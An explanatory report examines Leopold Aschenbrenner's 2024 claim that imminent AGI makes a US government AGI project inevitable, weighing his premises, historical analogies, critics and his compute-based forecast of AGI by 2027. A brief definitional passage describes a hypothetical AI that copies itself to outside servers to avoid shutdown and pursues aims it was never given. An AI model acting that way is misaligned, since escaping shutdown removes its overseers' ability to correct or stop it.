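# The 2024 argument that imminent AGI makes a US government AGI project inevitable

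## The proposals of 2024 and the ideas behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as skilled people at all or nearly all cognitive work. Nobody had built it in 2024, and the organisations that seemed closest were private companies. Between June and November of that year, three American publications treated its development as a question of national security.

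In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In October, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, use it to deter rivals, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that came over to its side. On 19 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, delivered its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

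These proposals had different aims and were not a single call for a Manhattan Project for AI. Aschenbrenner was mainly making a forecast, while Amodei sketched a foreign policy and did not ask for a state project. Only the Commission asked Congress for funding.

### The vocabulary

In this report, AGI means a system that can do many different jobs competently, such as an accountant's and a programmer's. The three publications do not share this definition. Aschenbrenner used a narrower and more practical test, whether models could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which he thought they could by 2027. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher than the first, since a system as good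 as a competent lawyer at legal work would meet the first in that field but fall well short of the second.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be much more capable than AGI as defined above, and the idea overlaps with what other writers call superintelligence.

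Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Chess programs have long played far better than any grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in weapons design, hacking, biology and most other fields.

An intelligence explosion is supposed to take AI from the level of skilled people to far above it. This is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were adding about half an order of magnitude of efficiency a year, which is roughly a tripling. Ten years at that pace gives five orders of magnitude, so the same hardware could do about 100,000 times as much. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI working on algorithms could make that decade of progress in a year or less.

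Amodei is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about speed, at least once AI has to act on the world. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform everything in days, because experiments on cells can't run faster than the cells themselves, hardware has to be built, and some problems need data that nobody has collected. The disagreement matters for policy because Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months in superintelligence might decide a war, and a few months matter less if a lead takes longer to have effects.

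A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its very expensive training process produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A spy who copied the weights from OpenAI would have the model without paying to train it, but would still need a large supply of chips to run it. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of his series that covers the government's role, Aschenbrenner calls the weights of a future system "literally a copy of superintelligence".

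Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and can no longer be corrected or stopped. An example would be a system that copied itself to outside servers before its developers could shut it down, then pursued aims they had never given it. If a terrorist used an obedient system to design a pathogen, that would not be loss of control, because the system would be doing what its user wanted. Aschenbrenner took both dangers seriously. He described reliable control of systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and he expected an intelligence explosion to leave very little time for solving it.

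### Aschenbrenner and his fund

Aschenbrenner comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, traced his career through interviews with friends, former colleagues and investors. Aschenbrenner worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how people could steer AI systems far smarter than themselves. A common training method relies on humans judging a model's answers, so it may fail once the answers are too hard for humans to judge.

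OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shown to three outside researchers for feedback, as people at OpenAI normally did at the time. He believed the real reason was an earlier memo in which he had warned that the company's security was nowhere near good enough to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Outsiders have no good way to settle this, but the dispute helps explain why the theft of weights became one of his main reasons for saying that private companies could not be left in charge. Within weeks of his firing, both leaders of the Superalignment team had left OpenAI and the company had dissolved the team.

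*Situational Awareness* appeared two months after the dismissal. AI safety researchers usually use the title phrase to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Aschenbrenner applied it to people, and thought that perhaps a few hundred, mostly in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. According to Goldman, the essays circulated widely among founders, investors and national security officials. An AI governance expert told her that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the frontier developers, and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them for everyone else.

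He launched an investment fund at the same time, also called Situational Awareness. It bought shares in listed companies that would profit from a great expansion of AI, including chip makers, data-centre businesses and electricity producers. Critics see a conflict of interest, because if enough people come to believe that AGI is near and that trillions of dollars will go into chips and power plants, the shares of such companies rise, and so does the value of the fund. Aschenbrenner's announcement of the essays used an investor's term in its opening claim that "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* listed takeaways from the essays and then warned readers that he was "not a disinterested party".

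Goldman reported that Aschenbrenner's fund had more than $1.5 billion under management in October 2025. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* put the fund's reported gain at 270 per cent for 2026 through May. A fall in AI shares then forced it to sell most of its listed holdings that July, many of them to the investment firm Citadel. By November it still managed more than $10 billion, down from more than $20 billion before the crisis, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. An estimated $5 billion of that was a stake in Anthropic, Amodei's company.

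Former colleagues told Goldman that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of his stoking a race with China or using AGI hype to raise money. Some people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI thought he had sold out. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said instead that Aschenbrenner was backing his beliefs with his own money. A spokesperson for the fund said that almost all of his net worth was in it.

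Douglas has a point about sincerity, since people rarely bet nearly everything they own on a forecast they don't believe. But sincere people also misjudge evidence that favours their investments, so the fund is still a good reason to check Aschenbrenner's claims against sources that have nothing to gain. This matters more for his forecast of AGI, because the fund gains most directly if AI spending keeps growing. His interest in a government takeover is much less obvious, because a state that took control of Anthropic's important decisions could easily make a $5 billion stake in the company worth less.

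Amodei has interests too, since he heads a frontier developer and his strategy would deny chips to foreign competitors. He acknowledged the general problem in his essay, writing that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI. He gave this as one reason Anthropic had said little about those benefits before.

### How the Manhattan Project began

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People on every side of the AGI debate cite it in their arguments, usually focusing on how it began. The account below mostly follows *IV. The Project*, where Aschenbrenner uses the story to make a point about how governments start to take a new development seriously.

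The physicist Leo Szilard saw that an atomic bomb might be possible well before most of his colleagues. They thought the prospect remote and mocked his appeals to keep the research secret. In 1939 he drafted a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Little happened over the next two years. Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist in the field, waited months to receive $6,000 for his research (about $135,000 in today's money). Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the work by at least a year.

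Meanwhile, as more experimental results came in, sceptical physicists began to change their minds. By Aschenbrenner's dating, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the United States did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941. Two years later Roosevelt and Churchill made the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact to pool their resources for building the bomb. Each promised not to use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

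Aschenbrenner concludes from this that a slow and clumsy start is little guide to what a government will eventually do. He argues that once most of the relevant scientists agreed that a bomb was close, the state acted on an enormous scale. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats his estimate that the Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product, which today would be about $100 billion a year.

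There is an awkward fact about December 1941 that his account passes over. Europe had been at war for more than two years by then, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that same month. The history therefore cannot tell us whether scientific agreement would have been enough in peacetime, and peacetime is the situation that his forecast has to cover. (Whether AI is enough like the bomb for the comparison to work at all is a further dispute.)

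The nuclear precedents also supply models for diplomacy. Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance along the lines of the Quebec Agreement that would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. Both he and Amodei proposed dealing with the rest of the world on the model of Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner did not want an AGI project to be kept from Congress and even the Vice President, as the Manhattan Project had been, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm its key officials.

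### Three questions that run together

Most arguments about a Manhattan Project for AI answer three questions at once: whether the US government will take over the development of AGI, whether it should, and whether the United States should be racing to build AGI at all. But a person can answer yes to one and no to another. A civil libertarian might expect a takeover and dread it. Someone who would welcome public control might think Washington too slow or too divided to manage it. And a person who thinks nobody should race to build superintelligence will object to the race whether the government or a company is running it.

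Aschenbrenner says that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting what will happen. Yet much of the same chapter argues that companies are unfit to handle superintelligence because they can't keep spies out, their chief executives would hold unaccountable power, and competition would push them to neglect safety. These are reasons why a government takeover would be good. He can use them as evidence that one is coming because he expects officials to find them as convincing as he does. A sound reason for the government to act helps to predict its behaviour only if the people in charge notice the reason, accept it and can act on it in time.

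The Commission said what should happen, but less clearly than the term "Manhattan Project" suggests. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. That could mean a central government laboratory, or the existing companies continuing roughly as before with a great deal of public money. Amodei wrote of close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, which is even less clear about who would be in charge.

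All three agreed that the lead was worth seeking. Aschenbrenner and Amodei said they feared what authoritarian states would do with such systems if they had them first. Neither expected the lead to make AI safe by itself, and Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could "spend" part of it on solving safety problems before going further. For anyone who accepts these views, the choice between a state project and private companies depends largely on which is more likely to get ahead, stay ahead and keep its systems under control along the way.

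## Why a government project was said to be inevitable

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner tells a story in which Washington ignores AGI for a while, becomes frightened and takes charge. He doesn't set it out as a list of premises, but the story needs roughly these five:

1. AI capabilities keep leaping. Aschenbrenner expected shocking advances by about 2025 or 2026, when AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028 it would begin to automate software engineering and other office work on a wide scale.
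2. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow soon afterwards.
3. Something frightening turns AI into a matter of national security. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems by itself, or investigators might discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading American developers.
4. The US government does not leave a decisive military technology to private companies.
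5. Once officials are alarmed, which he expected around 2026 or 2027, the government manages to act quickly.

If all five are true, some form of government AGI project will be under way by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030, so a project that began much later would start too late to serve most of the purposes he had in mind.

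Some of these premises have much better support than others. The one about capabilities depends on Aschenbrenner's separate forecast of AGI by about 2027, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed closer scrutiny. As evidence of growing agreement among experts, Aschenbrenner pointed to 2023, when AGI, until then a fringe topic that people hesitated to raise, became the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. He thought a couple more years like that would be enough. The premise that a frightening event will occur is a guess, although a reasonable one, since such an event could have several causes.

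His case that the state would not leave superintelligence to companies rests mostly on how absurd the alternative sounds. He asked readers to imagine that the United States had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber improvise. He also reported that the idea of a government project surprised his friends in San Francisco, but that most of them found it obvious once they had considered it. This is weak evidence about Washington, because people who already believe that superintelligence is coming are not a good sample of the officials who would have to be persuaded.

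### What the response to Covid shows

Aschenbrenner relied on history, especially a few weeks in early 2020, to argue that the government would eventually act quickly. In late February, he could see that Covid infections were growing exponentially and would soon overwhelm hospitals. Almost nobody around him seemed to take the threat seriously, and the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Aschenbrenner bought masks and bet against the stock market.

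Aschenbrenner compared AI to Covid. In early 2020 the United States shut down within a few weeks, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 per cent of GDP. He called the response "late, crude, blunt", but it was also enormous. He concluded that governments are bad at seeing where an exponential trend is heading, but respond with extraordinary force once the threat feels close. He expected the same to happen with AI, with soaring share prices alerting people to it much as the market crash had made many of them take Covid seriously.

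The Covid analogy does answer the objection that Washington would never pay much attention to AGI because it was paying little in 2024. Someone could have made the same mistake about Covid in February 2020. The pandemic also showed that a badly run government can spend a great deal of money quickly.

But governments mostly already knew how to do the things they did so quickly in 2020, such as sending out payments and closing schools. Directing research at the frontier of a new technology is much harder. For the Covid vaccines, Washington relied largely on contracts with private companies, which kept running their own laboratories. The Covid threat was also easier to see. Officials could count infections and deaths every day, whereas experts may still disagree about whether a system counts as AGI after somebody has built it.

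Covid and the Second World War are also cases in which the government eventually acted. To know how often alarm leads to drastic action, we would need to include cases in which the government didn't act. Futerman (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, pointed out that many diseases have never provoked emergency measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a 2024 response to the essays, took Covid as a warning that officials might go on talking about healthy American competition until they woke up one day to a very different world. Assuming Aschenbrenner's timeline was roughly right, Mowshowitz gave at most a 70 per cent chance that both the American and Chinese governments would understand the situation in time.

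### Five reasons for putting the state in charge

Aschenbrenner gave five reasons why only the state could handle superintelligence. Some of them support his prediction much better than others.

Aschenbrenner began with defence. He thought superintelligence would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. The urgent task, in his view, would be to build protection against superhuman hackers, engineered pathogens and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy American nuclear forces before the US could use them. Civilian uses would come later and could be private, he argued. Boeing, for example, built bombers in partnership with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

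A defence official who believed all this would want access to superintelligence, but access might be enough without government control. The US military bought its B-52s without taking control of Boeing, and it could try to buy superintelligent systems on similar terms.

Another reason concerns the chain of command. Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private AI company could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government. The company's staff could not stop this by refusing to cooperate, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He trusted the constitution, the courts and the custom by which generals refuse illegal orders, since these have lasted for centuries. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He presumably meant OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman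 as chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.)

The argument is fairly strong as a prediction, because governments do not usually tolerate private armies, but it is flawed as a justification. Aschenbrenner noticed that automation could leave a company with no employees able to block a coup by refusing to take part, but he did not apply the same reasoning to governments. An automated army would remove the same protection against a president, who would no longer need generals who could refuse an illegal order.

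He thought the risk of theft was sufficient reason for a government project. If stealing the model weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, probably no private company could stop it. Researchers would have to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, accept limits on their freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information. The state would also have to guard the data centres. He thought it fairly likely that the discovery of an infiltration would set off the Project, because every member of Congress would then have a strong opinion about it.

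The security argument is probably the strongest of Aschenbrenner's reasons as a forecast, because a theft could plausibly trigger government action and the intelligence agencies already do similar work. Mowshowitz also agreed with him most on this point. But the government already imposes strict security rules on defence contractors that choose their own managers and products. Officials could respond to a theft by imposing similar rules on frontier developers, without starting a government project.

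Aschenbrenner also thought that ordinary regulation might suit slow AI development but would fail to handle safety decisions during an intelligence explosion, when the situation could change every week. He imagined officials with ambiguous evidence about whether the next system would stay under control. While considering a three-month delay in training it, they learn that China may have stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He thought competing companies would be tempted to carry on, and that even those that wanted to slow down would need to coordinate. He admitted he was not confident that a government project would handle such choices competently.

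This is a serious reason to give somebody authority over all the companies at once. It is much weaker support for the prediction that a government project will happen, because officials would first have to understand a technical danger that many of them may never have thought about, whereas they can worry about Chinese spies without any technical knowledge.

His last reason was that maintaining international order would require pooling the resources of allied countries, protecting data centres from sabotage or attack, and stopping Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage. Only governments could do these things. But a government can enforce limits on other countries' AI without running its own AI laboratory, so the need for diplomacy and force does not settle who should build the systems.

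In one of his headings, Aschenbrenner called the Project inevitable but not certain to be good. The government might also take over AGI development out of panic or a wish for power, so his prediction could be correct even if all five of his reasons were bad. If the companies are still fully in charge in 2029, the prediction will have been wrong, but we still won't know whether they ought to be in charge.

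### How likely the whole chain is

A story can be convincing at every step and still be unlikely overall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true. (These numbers are invented, and so are the others in the table below.) If the premises are independent, so that the truth of one has no effect on the chances of the others, we multiply:

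0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

That is a one in three chance, although each premise looked like a good bet.

The premises are not independent, because a big leap in capabilities would help to persuade sceptical scientists and make a frightening demonstration more likely. If the first premise still has an 80 per cent chance of being true, but each later one has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five rises to about 65 per cent.

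Even if one step in the chain fails, there might still be, say, a 30 per cent chance that the government starts a project for a different reason, such as a war over Taiwan.

| Invented assumptions | Chance of a project |
|---|---|
| Independent premises, no other route | 33% |
| Linked premises, no other route | 65% |
| Independent premises, with other routes | 53% |
| Linked premises, with other routes | 76% |

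Multiplying five probabilities is therefore not a fair way to dismiss Aschenbrenner's argument, and people who do this to long arguments often forget both corrections. The links between the steps can also weaken his argument. Very rapid progress makes officials more likely to become alarmed but leaves them less time to pass a budget and organize a project before superintelligence arrives.

The US government has funded a large AI programme before, when AGI was nowhere near. In the 1980s the Reagan administration launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious effort to advance AI in general. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attributes it to hopes for new military capabilities and private business, and to fear that Japan would dominate the field. The programme spent a billion dollars and failed to meet its goals. A similar programme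 in 2028 might make Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project look right without showing that he was right about AGI.

Mowshowitz gave estimates that he said he held lightly and warned might be inconsistent. He put an 85 per cent chance on trends such as growth in computing power continuing until they hit physical limits, and about a 50 per cent chance on this producing roughly the capabilities that Aschenbrenner expected. If the timeline and the rest of the model were roughly correct, he put about a 70 per cent chance on some form of soft nationalization, which means government control of a company's important decisions through contracts, orders and rules, without ownership. Multiplying these figures gives about 30 per cent, though Mowshowitz did not do so himself. He did not tie his estimate for capabilities to a strict date, so the result is not a forecast for 2028 in particular.

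None of these figures is close to certainty. For five independent premises to give a 95 per cent chance of a project, each would need to be about 99 per cent likely. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 only "strikingly plausible", so he can't consistently think a project by 2028 is inevitable if it depends on AGI arriving on that schedule.

The chapter also makes a more modest, defensible claim that if people in the AI companies are right about what they are building, the government will of course step in by the end. This conditional claim sets aside the uncertainty about whether AGI is near. Mowshowitz's estimate of 70 per cent responds to this claim, so even a sympathetic critic who accepted the premise about the technology thought a government project was likely but not inevitable.

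### What would count as "some form" of project

Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" and left its legal structure open. The project might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power. The developers might agree to merge more or less voluntarily. He thought literal nationalization was possible but not necessary.

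If a contract to use a company's AI model counts as a government project, it is hard to see how the prediction could ever have failed, since the Pentagon has long bought software from large technology companies. The date is also somewhat flexible. Aschenbrenner wrote that an important open question was "not if but when" the government would step in. The prediction can be proven wrong if it means a project by the end of 2028, but not if it means only that there will be one eventually.

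Elsewhere in the same chapter, he made the more specific claims that the leading developers would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Anyone can check these at the end of 2028. But they are details of the scenario he thought most likely, so he could be wrong about the merger and still be right that the government would take charge.

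His reasons for wanting the state involved suggest that a better test is whether the government can overrule the company's chief executive. He wanted a public chain of command because he did not think a chief executive should be able to decide alone what to do with superintelligence. In his example of a hard choice about safety, somebody has to decide whether to delay a training run by three months. If the government can order the delay and make the company obey, the arrangement does what he said the Project was for, even if the company keeps its name and shareholders. No number of contracts is enough if the chief executive can still refuse.

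He also wrote that "one way or another, the USG [US government] will be at the helm." This fits the same test and rules out the government being merely a customer. Mowshowitz doubted that the Boeing model would pass that test. He expected soft nationalization of some kind, but wasn't convinced that it would give the government real control, and he wondered who would feel in charge. Read this way, the prediction can be falsified, but it is much bolder than the words "some form" suggest.

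### Whether the prediction helps to cause the race

Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner's forecast helps to bring about the dangerous race between nations that it describes, just as a newspaper that predicts a bank's collapse may well cause it if enough readers hurry to take their money out.

The argument rests on a theory from international relations about securitization, the process that turns an issue into a matter of survival. A person with enough authority declares that something threatens the existence of a nation or some other group. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take measures that normal politics would never allow. The size of the danger alone does not determine whether this happens. Futerman gives the example of a coal power station near a border, whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to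 bomb it. But if a missile fired across the same border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

Futerman then draws on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, which compared efforts to deal with ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. According to Futerman, Sears found that these efforts tended to fail when the great powers treated the issue as one of national survival instead of a danger to everyone. Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner encourages this failure, and counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Word counts are weak evidence about an essay on American policy, but the essay does say far more about the danger of China winning than about the danger to everyone from building superintelligence at all.

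Futerman's better argument is that if AGI is as expensive as Aschenbrenner says, it may need public funding on a scale that Congress would approve only for national survival. Without alarm about national security, there would be no Project, AGI would take longer, and governments would find it easier to agree on a pause, since they would only be giving up something expensive that they had never wanted to buy. On this view, by raising that alarm, Aschenbrenner creates the condition his own prediction depends on.

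That argument has weakened, because private investors turned out to be willing to spend on the same scale. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in American data centres would reach $3 trillion by 2029. If companies can raise that kind of money themselves, a refusal by Congress to pay for AGI may not slow it down much. (This also hurts Aschenbrenner, who expected Congress to get involved partly because of the trillions that AGI would cost.)

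Futerman's own evidence raises another difficulty for his argument. If great powers have usually put national survival first, they may well do so again with AI, whatever a former OpenAI researcher writes. The history that makes the national framing look dangerous also makes it look likely to prevail, which would make the outcome less dependent on anyone predicting it.

It is hard to say how much influence Aschenbrenner had. Futerman noted that an Economist article about "situational awareness" did not mention his name. But Aschenbrenner worked on policy as well as forecasts. According to *Zvi on A Playbook for AI Policy at the Manhattan Institute*, the policy writer Nick Whitaker consulted him on AI proposals for that institute, a conservative think tank. There is nothing wrong with advising on policy, but it is an attempt to change what happens, which makes it harder to treat his account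 of the future as neutral.

Some readers also objected to the tone. One commenter on Futerman's post agreed with much of what Aschenbrenner said about timelines but disliked the flattering suggestion that a tiny elite understood the future and that its coolest members would one day join the Project, which seemed to the commenter like an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another replied that these were mostly factual claims, and that people who thought them wrong should explain why. Both points seem right, since a seductive style is a reason to check the claims more carefully but doesn't make them false.

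Aschenbrenner defended speaking early by arguing that if a government project is coming anyway, "earlier seems better". A couple of years' warning would allow time to improve security through a crash programme, prepare key officials, and build a working merged laboratory. If the government stepped in only at the very end, he argued, spies would already have stolen the secrets and the model weights.

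This is a good reply for anyone who already accepts the forecast, but for others it assumes the point in dispute, because a warning meant to improve the project could also bring about one that was not otherwise certain to happen. Futerman thinks the useful preparations do not need a national alarm, since companies and agencies could improve computer security and restrict the spread of model weights through normal politics. That seems plausible for better locks and passwords, but less so for constant surveillance of researchers and limits on their freedom to quit. Aschenbrenner thought these measures would eventually be necessary, and democracies seldom impose them outside an emergency.

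The AI Now Institute worries that talk of inevitability instead gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of present-day AI, because AGI is supposedly coming whatever anyone does and another company will build it if this one doesn't. The institute sees both the Biden and Trump administrations as enablers that used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead. A government that acts this way might give the companies everything they ask for and never take control of them.

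Lindsay adds that many people benefit from the alarm. AI companies can use fear of AGI to support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, while defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons can point to a possible Chinese victory. Lindsay is an extreme sceptic who put the chance of AGI in 2027 at approximately zero, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on that forecast. Most of the groups he lists would gain from bigger contracts. AI companies, at least, have little to gain from a government that can overrule them, so the people with the most reason to spread the alarm may also resist the takeover it is supposed to produce.

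### The first replies from safety writers

People who worried that superintelligence might kill everyone agreed with parts of the essays. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence is likely to be lethal, thought Aschenbrenner was right about several important things: that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away, not more than 50; that it could kill everyone if people handled it badly; and that the companies building it were not taking the risks or their own security seriously. Bensinger was glad that somebody had said this so bluntly.

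Bensinger disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether people could control the resulting AI. Aschenbrenner thought that, with enough time and a lead over China, researchers could probably muddle through alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what their developers intend. Bensinger thought that the field had only guesswork and half-formed ideas, and that a race would kill everyone regardless of who won. He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI until the science was radically better. If governments weren't ready for that, they could first confine frontier development to a small number of monitored computing centres, with the same rules for every country that signed up and no exceptions for governments.

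Mowshowitz was less certain and took a position between the two. He showed Aschenbrenner a draft of his response, and after some discussion found that they agreed more than he had expected. Aschenbrenner confirmed that he was not arguing that America should do whatever it takes to win a race. He thought a close race would almost certainly end badly, and that only a government project with proper security could gain a large enough lead to allow some caution. Mowshowitz accepted much of this but still did not want America to move faster towards superintelligence. He thought alignment was far harder than Aschenbrenner did, and that believing a race was inevitable could help cause one.

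These replies show that Aschenbrenner needs a further premise to get from government intervention to a government AGI project, namely that officials who take control will choose to build AGI. Bensinger also wanted the government to step in, and for some of the same reasons, but to stop the work. A government could accept that AGI is near, see a terrifying demonstration, decide that private companies must not have superintelligence, and conclude that nobody else should have it either.

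David Manheim, another writer on AI risk, found the story odd because it seemed to require a government clever enough to see the military value of AGI and nationalize the developers in time, yet unable to understand that it might lose control of what it built. But governments can be that inconsistent, and the people who first notice a new weapon are often not the people who worry about accidents.

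Aschenbrenner argued that stopping development would not work. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the advantage of getting it first, and any agreement would be too easy to break. Mowshowitz thought this was too pessimistic, because training such systems takes huge, expensive computing facilities that are hard to hide. He gave at least even odds that a lasting agreement was possible in principle once both sides understood the incentives.

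## The forecast of AGI by about 2027

Aschenbrenner expected the government to act soon because he expected AGI soon. He argued for this timeline in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, by "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimated how many OOMs separated GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from GPT-4, its 2023 model. He then estimated that developers would add about as many again by the end of 2027, and asked what a second jump of that size would produce.

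### The sum

He measures effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a better algorithm gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, he counts it as a tenfold increase in effective compute.

Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, mostly because companies kept spending more, and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another half. His best evidence on algorithms came from image recognition, where researchers published their methods. The computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about half an order of magnitude each year from 2012 to 2021. Estimates for language models were similar but much less certain, because the leading developers had stopped publishing the details.

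Over four years, the trends give:

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the effective compute

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years, trends alone | Next four years, his range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess was an increase of about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. If algorithms supply two of those orders, hardware has to supply three, which would take a cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more. He called two orders of extra computing power very likely by the end of 2027, but three only plausible. He also said that his forecast required only believing in "straight lines on a graph", yet the straight lines give slightly less than the bottom of his range for GPT-2 to GPT-4. The gap is small for an estimate this rough, but it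 makes "another jump of the same size" a somewhat optimistic reading of his own figures.

The sum leaves out a third source of progress, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". A model may have abilities that its users can't access, just as a student who had to answer every maths problem instantly would seem worse at maths than she was. Letting models work through a problem in steps, use tools and check their answers makes them more useful without a bigger training run. He cited tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which such improvements raised the share of tasks completed by the same underlying GPT-4 from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

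He thought the biggest gain would come from letting models think for longer. By his estimate, GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions would be equivalent to months. This was a good prediction. Within a few months of the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models.

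Aschenbrenner's main worry about the trend was a shortage of data. Developers had already used much of the useful text on the internet, and training a model on the same text repeatedly eventually yields almost no improvement. He admitted there was "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that developers would find a way for models to learn from practice. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had improved this way, playing millions of games against itself after first imitating expert games.

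### From computing power to a researcher's job

The weakest step in the forecast is the inference that if developers do get 100,000 times the effective compute, the resulting model will be able to do an AI researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and argued that another jump of that size should take models past people with PhDs. He acknowledged that the analogy was highly imperfect, but the forecast depends heavily on it. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on standardized tests but could not have done a summer office job. Nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate passing exams from doing research.

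He answered the objection that more compute only makes models better at predicting text by citing OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems also followed a smooth trend across six orders of magnitude of compute. In a footnote he added that finding such trends is usually a matter of choosing the right graph. That makes the trends less impressive, because someone who tries enough graphs will probably find a straight line. Coding problems are also short and have answers that a computer can check, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and keep working on a project for months when the early results are confusing.

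He also used AGI in two senses. One was AI that could do an AI researcher's job, and the other was AI that could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. He connected the two by arguing that automated researchers would quickly solve any remaining problems in automating the other jobs. AI would therefore be able to do an accountant's job by 2027 only if the intelligence explosion happens roughly as he described.

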